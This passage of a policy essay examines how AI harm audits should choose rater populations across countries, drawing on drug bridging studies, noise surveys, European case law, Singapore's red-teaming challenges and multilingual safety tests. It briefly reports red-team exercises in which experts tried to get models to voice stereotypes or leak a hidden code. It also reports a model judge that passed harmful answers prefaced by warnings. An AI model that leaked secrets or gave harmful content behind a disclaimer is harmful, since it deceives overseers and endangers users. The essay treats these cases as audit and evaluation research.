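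Believers could fairly reply that an explanation does not let outsiders feel what the founder means to them. Their distress is real, and the distress an insult causes is part of its harm as well as evidence of it. A regulator who clears the account should therefore not report that it hurt nobody. The decision is justified because people outside the religion are entitled to discuss its history, even when this is painful for believers. There is less reason to protect a slur, because people can discuss the minority's history and beliefs without it. The distinction will not always be this clear, since some believers see an attack on their faith as an attack on themselves, and some writers use criticism of a religion to disguise abuse of its members.

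An informed public can also be unjust. If outsiders learned what the slur meant and most still called it harmless because they disliked the minority, more explanation would not help. The minority would already have detected the harm, and the problem would be the majority's authority to dismiss it. Goodin's limit on majorities would then apply to the slur as it does to the wedding.

The dispute about community judgment is partly about how much authority a community needs. A community needs much less authority to decide what enters its own classrooms than a regulator needs to remove an output from a whole country. The teachers in Hawaiʻi mostly wanted help with local decisions, such as whether to use a lesson plan, and seldom talked about changing AI systems for everyone. Their schools also have a mandate to teach Hawaiian culture, which gives knowledge of that culture a public standing it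 would lack in many other settings.

Even so, the teachers did not agree on who should run a community audit. Participants in one workshop favoured state education officials, another group wanted no government or political involvement, and a third was interested in letting each school decide. A vote would not have settled the matter, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote. Miller describes the same problem in democracies, which cannot choose their first members democratically. A regulator also faces it if it polls people on whom to poll, so a body that already has legal authority has to choose the reference population and be accountable for that choice.

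## One system in many countries: how an audit could be designed

Even after a regulator has settled whose judgments count in its own country, many other countries may regulate the same AI system. The company usually offers the same system everywhere and would rather pay for one audit than for one in each country. The auditor then has to decide whether to combine the judgments of raters from different countries and, if so, how.

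Suppose a chatbot operates in ten countries and an auditor wants verdicts on about 1,000 outputs. The table compares four designs, with invented panel sizes.

| Design | Who rates what | Ratings needed | Comparability between countries | Who can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled panel | 100 raters, ten from each country, judge all 1,000 outputs | 100,000 | Poor, with only ten raters per country | Any single country |
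| National panels with national verdicts | 50 raters in each country judge all 1,000 outputs | 500,000 | Good, if the outputs and the question are the same | Minorities within each country |
| Shared core plus local additions | The pooled panel judges 700 outputs; 50 raters in each country judge 100 local ones | 120,000 | Limited: one common result on the core, none on the additions | Any single country on the core; minorities within a country on the additions |
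| Main panel plus local studies | 50 raters in one country judge all 1,000 outputs; 50 in each of the other nine judge 100 of them again | 95,000 | Good, but only for the 100 outputs | Everyone outside the main country, on the other 900 outputs |

The pooled panel gives the company a single result, which is useful for comparing two versions of its chatbot. But if all ten Indonesian raters find a joke gravely insulting, they supply only a fifth of the votes needed for a majority.

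National panels avoid this, but the company then has to act on ten verdicts. If it removes everything that any panel flags, the strictest country decides for the other nine, as American judges feared would happen with obscenity on the internet. If it adapts the chatbot to each country, it has to know where its users are and maintain ten sets of rules. A minority that lives in many countries may also be outvoted on every national panel, as Roma people would be in Slovakia, Romania and Spain. An auditor might do better to recruit one Roma panel across borders.

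National results are comparable only if the panels judged the same things. Saakyan and colleagues distinguish a crossed design, in which raters from different countries judge the same items, from a nested one, in which each country's raters judge different items. If a Japanese panel flags 8 per cent of Japanese outputs and a French panel flags 4 per cent of French ones, the chatbot may behave worse in Japanese or the Japanese raters may be stricter. The auditor could find out which by having both panels also judge the same translated outputs, as long as the translations keep the meaning.

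A regulator would also have to find someone to run the panels. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems in use in South and Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They argue that auditors appear where someone pays for audits, so they blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill and want development banks and other funders to require audits. They work for an organisation that carries out such audits and so have an interest in this remedy, but a regulator in Nairobi would still face the shortage.

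### Bridging studies in drug approval

Drug regulators have long experience checking whether results from one population apply to another. Their main guideline, ICH E5, was issued in 1998 by an international body of regulators and drug companies. Under it, a company that has tested a drug in one region does not automatically have to repeat all its trials to sell the drug in another. The regulator first considers whether the drug is likely to be sensitive to "ethnic factors", which include genes, diet and medical practice. If so, it may ask for a bridging study, a smaller study in the new region. If patients there respond similarly, the regulator can accept the foreign trials. It may also accept them with a different dose in the new region.

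An AI auditor could copy this procedure. Judgments of harms that depend on slang, religion or gestures are likely to vary between populations, while judgments of explicit death threats probably do not. The auditor would then run the local studies mainly on the harms where judgments are likely to vary, and pay for a full national panel only where the main panel's results did not hold.

Having a local panel judge only a sample of outputs saves less work than it seems to when harm is rare. Suppose the main panel flags 40 of 1,000 outputs, a harm rate of 4 per cent. A local panel then judges those 40 again, along with 60 randomly chosen outputs that the main panel cleared. It flags 36 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. That second result, 5 per cent, suggests that local people would object to about 48 of all 960 cleared outputs. The local harm rate would then be about 8.4 per cent, about twice the main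 panel's figure. But with only 60 cleared outputs in the sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between 5 and 17 per cent.

Testing 400 cleared outputs instead would narrow the range to roughly 7 to 11 per cent, but the whole audit would need 248,000 ratings across nine countries, about half as many as full national panels would need. An auditor who retested only the flagged outputs would need far fewer ratings but would learn nothing about what the main panel had missed.

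The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. First, doctors in Osaka and Ohio can measure blood pressure with the same instrument, and they agree that a stroke is bad. In an audit of offence, the raters are the instrument, and their reactions are part of what the auditor is trying to measure. If Japanese and American raters disagree, both panels may be right about their own populations, and no adjustment comparable to changing a drug's dose will resolve the disagreement. Second, a pill is chemically the same in both countries, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer in each language.

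### What noise surveys have standardised

Noise regulators already treat people's reported annoyance as a harm. In its 2018 guidelines for Europe, the World Health Organization based its recommended limits partly on the noise level at which 10 per cent of people are highly annoyed. EU law now includes formulas to estimate how many residents are highly annoyed by noise from roads, railways and aircraft.

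These estimates rely on surveys from many countries, so researchers needed a question that means the same in each language. The technical specification ISO/TS 15666, first published in 2003 and revised in 2021, provides one. Residents rate how much a particular source of noise has bothered, disturbed or annoyed them at home over roughly the past 12 months, once on a scale of five words, from "not at all" to "extremely", and once on a scale from 0 to 10.

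The researchers who developed the question asked native speakers of nine languages to judge how strong various expressions were, then chose five words in each language that divided the scale into similar steps. An auditor could do the same for "slightly insulting" and "very insulting". Otherwise, one country could look stricter than another only because the translator picked a weaker word for "very".

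Survey results can go out of date even when the question is good. American regulators long relied on a curve, based on work from the 1970s, that predicted that an average noise level of 65 decibels would highly annoy about 12 per cent of people. In 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration published a survey of more than 10,000 people near 20 airports that put the figure for aircraft noise at that level between 60 and 71 per cent. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, but it is too large to ignore.

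Sound has a physical measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion, so an official can predict, before a new road opens, how many people it will annoy. Insults have no such measure, so an auditor has to ask people about the outputs or train a model to imitate their answers. Residents surveyed about noise also report on a year of living with it, while a rater usually reads an output once.

In noise law, as in the audits discussed here, real annoyance does not always count. Since 2011, German law has normally not treated the noise children make at nurseries and playgrounds as a harmful environmental effect, however many neighbours complain. The legislature decided that children are entitled to play, and a regulator might similarly decide that a chatbot may describe a gay couple's wedding.

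### When to defer to national standards

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, decides how far national standards may differ by allowing each state a "margin of appreciation", or room for its own judgment. *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) concerned the British authorities' seizure of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included a chapter on sex and was on sale in other European countries. The Court found no common European conception of morals and thought that national authorities were better placed to judge what their society required. It upheld the seizure but said it would still supervise such decisions.

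The margin is wide where European states disagree about morals or religion. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), the Court accepted the seizure of a film that mocked God, Jesus and Mary, partly because most people in the Tyrol were Catholic. The margin is much narrower where a restriction treats some people as less than equal. *Macatė v Lithuania* (2023) concerned a book of fairy tales, two of which included same-sex marriages. The authorities had the book labelled as potentially harmful to children under 14, and the Court held unanimously that this violated the author's freedom of expression.

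An auditor could use the doctrine to sort harms before choosing a design. National panels could set different limits on sexual explicitness, swearing and perhaps mockery of religion, but they could not declare a polite mention of a minority harmful, however many of their members thought so. The shared core would then contain content that no country may tolerate, such as threats, and content that no country may forbid.

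The doctrine was designed for an international court reviewing decisions by states, which answer to voters and have courts of their own. It gives no reason to defer to 50 paid raters, still less to a company that claims to follow local taste. It is also little help outside Europe, where countries may have no common court to rule that a national standard has gone too far. *Otto-Preminger-Institut* shows another drawback, because deferring to the Tyrol meant siding with the majority there.

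### Singapore's tests in nine and then fourteen countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has tried something close to a shared core with local additions. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 in which 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tried to get four AI models to express stereotypes in response to everyday requests. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

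The experts first voted on which biases mattered most in their countries. The organisers then set four shared categories (gender, geography or nationality, race or religion, and social class) and a fifth, open category for biases particular to a country. The open category included caste in India, physical appearance in South Korea and prejudice against the young in Vietnam.

Participants flagged responses they considered biased, and an annotator decided whether to accept each one. In the in-person round, one annotator per country judged the responses in regional languages, while staff linked to IMDA judged those in English. The annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of 1,380 flagged responses in regional languages and 49.2 per cent of 829 in English. IMDA takes the higher rate in regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors may have affected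 the results.

The change of judges could be one such factor. The gap was widest in the open category. There, the local annotators accepted 77.3 per cent of flagged responses, their highest rate for any category, while the English-language judges accepted 44.3 per cent, their lowest. People in Singapore may have failed to recognise some harms specific to Vietnam or India. But the prompts also differed, so the figures don't show how much of the gap came from the judges' knowledge and how much from the models' behaviour. IMDA could have tested this by having the local annotators judge the English responses too.

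IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of the project. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as a failure to include other regions, but IMDA points out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. With only one annotator per country, such cases depend on one person's opinion.

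IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers a second round, held in January 2026 with more than 80 experts from 14 countries. This time the participants tried to make seven test applications leak a hidden code, in English and in a regional language. Most types of attack succeeded more often in the regional languages. A participant either gets the code or does not, so nobody needs to judge the result and countries are easier to compare, but the round no longer tested what people in each country find harmful.

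### The safety institutes' joint tests

A network of government bodies that test AI, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run several joint exercises. The first was a pilot that used public benchmarks, including one covering 14 languages, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. It measured what models can do, such as solving school maths problems, and did not involve people judging harm.

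The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Each participating institute then judged the answers in one to three languages, following a guide written in Singapore. A language model also scored the same answers.

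On average across languages, the human annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Answers were usually somewhat worse in other languages than in English. The model judge disagreed with the annotators on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

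This was roughly a set of national panels, but Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. They attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences between verdicts in English and in other languages to real differences in the answers. That is reassuring about the annotators, but it also confirms that the panels were judging different material.

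The reference population can easily change during a test, as it did in the Cantonese one. Canada's institute translated the prompts for speakers in Hong Kong, then judged the answers in the legal and cultural context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer worked as tests, including one about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. To define a panel, an auditor who asks for "Cantonese raters" therefore also has to say where they live and whose law applies.

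The next exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Like Singapore, the network moved towards harms whose assessment depends less on who is judging.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), the network's guide for outside evaluators, advises them to check automated scores "against human judgements on a representative sample". This seems to mean a sample of answers, and the guide does not specify whose judgments to use. It also recommends using the same criteria and graders for every system compared. That is sensible for comparing two models in one country, but across countries it would favour a single panel, because national panels have different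 graders. The guide mostly covers tests of capability and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a harm rate measures.

### Test items written for each country

Translated prompts can miss harms that do not exist in the original language. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 5,500 items for ten countries: France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It is the most developed example of a test that adds local items to a shared core.

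One part tests whether a model helps with harmful requests. It covers 25 subjects common to all countries, such as phone scams, and 25 chosen for each country. South Korea's include fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. AI models proposed the subjects and wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country chose among them.

The other part tests whether a model recognises a local taboo inside an ordinary request. For example, a user in Türkiye might ask for help planning an event and mention in passing that the leftover bread will go in the bin, which many people there consider disrespectful. The ten leading models in the test recognised 83.2 per cent of the taboos when the request was short and direct, but only 49.9 per cent when the taboo was a minor detail. They did best on American taboos (69.5 per cent) and worst on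 Indian and Turkish ones (both under 40 per cent). Newer models have since replaced most of the ten models tested.

Choi and colleagues chose annotators who had lived in their country for at least 15 years and had a university degree and relevant expertise. Ten of the 20 were also co-authors. The two annotators for each country nearly always agreed on whether an item was valid, but only moderately on how to rate it. Such people are well suited to finding harms that an outsider would miss, but they cannot show how many people in their country share their concerns. If two educated Turks agree that throwing away bread is disrespectful, a regulator still does not know whether 20 or 80 per cent of the country would mind if a chatbot failed to mention it. An auditor could use experts like these to write the local items and then have a larger local panel rate them.

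### What the law says about the population

The AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement in Article 10, which governs the data that companies use to train and test high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or education. Paragraph 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires these data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, with regard to the people on whom the company intends the system to be used. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as the system's purpose requires.

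If a company sells an AI interviewer to employers in Poland and Portugal, it could hardly satisfy paragraph 4 of Article 10 with test interviews from Texas. If raters label the test interviews for rudeness, there is a good argument that their labels should suit the setting too, because Article 10 lists labelling among the data practices a company must manage. But the article does not mention raters, and a company could argue that only the interviews have to be representative. Article 10 would usually not apply to an ordinary chatbot that insults people, because it is not a high-risk system.

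The duty also does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing technical standards on dataset quality and bias. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty, so a line in one of these standards about who labels test data could matter more in practice than the article itself.

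The clearest official wording on raters is in the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It says that evaluations involving human subjects should be "representative of the relevant population". This applies to the people in the evaluation as well as the data. Whoever runs the evaluation decides which population is relevant, so a company could choose its users, the public or the people its outputs describe.

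Newer audit laws do not seem to fill this gap. Illinois's law covers only the most severe harms and does not appear to name a reference population. The EU's audit rules for large platforms require representative samples of evidence but do not specify who labels them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of specifying one number and little else in an audit law. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose job candidates have had to publish the results of a yearly independent bias audit. The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age or disability, and sets no minimum ratio.

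An AI interviewer that humiliated every candidate would still have a perfect ratio of 1 if it advanced every group at the same rate. An employer that has never used a tool may also rely on an audit based on other employers' candidates, who may differ from its own. A law that required only "the percentage of raters who find outputs harmful" would invite the same problem, because companies would publish the percentage and readers could not tell whose opinion it was.

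### What an audit report should disclose about its raters

Auditors should take care in how they classify raters by country. Saakyan and colleagues prefer to use the country where a rater has lived longest or was born, because recent immigrants may not yet share local values. They trust nationality less, partly because people with more than one may give crowdwork sites whichever earns the highest pay. An audit report should also avoid identifying individual raters when it presents small groups.

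With those precautions, an audit report should disclose:

- **The reference rater population**, who chose it, and the legal provision or argument that justifies the choice.
- **Recruitment**: where the auditor found the raters, what they earned, how many declined or dropped out, and whether any worked for the company or the auditor.
- **Who they were**: how many raters lived in each country and for how long, their languages, and their age, gender and membership of affected groups where the law allows the auditor to ask.
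- **Who was missing**: the groups in the population that the panel did not reach, and how their absence might change the result.
- **The workload**: how many people judged each output, and how many outputs the busiest rater judged.
- **The question**: its exact wording in every language, how the auditor checked the translations, and whether raters answered for themselves or for others.
- **The material**: whether panels in different countries judged the same outputs, translations or newly generated ones, and what background they saw.
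- **The aggregation rule**: the weights and the threshold, and proof that the auditor fixed them before collecting ratings.
- **Separate results**: the spread of answers and the margin of error for each country and affected group, before any averaging.
- **Overruled verdicts**: the outputs on which the auditor or regulator set aside a panel's majority, and the reasons.
- **Dates**: when the raters answered, and which version of the system produced the outputs.
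- **Any model judge**: its version and prompt, and how often it missed what human raters in each group had flagged.
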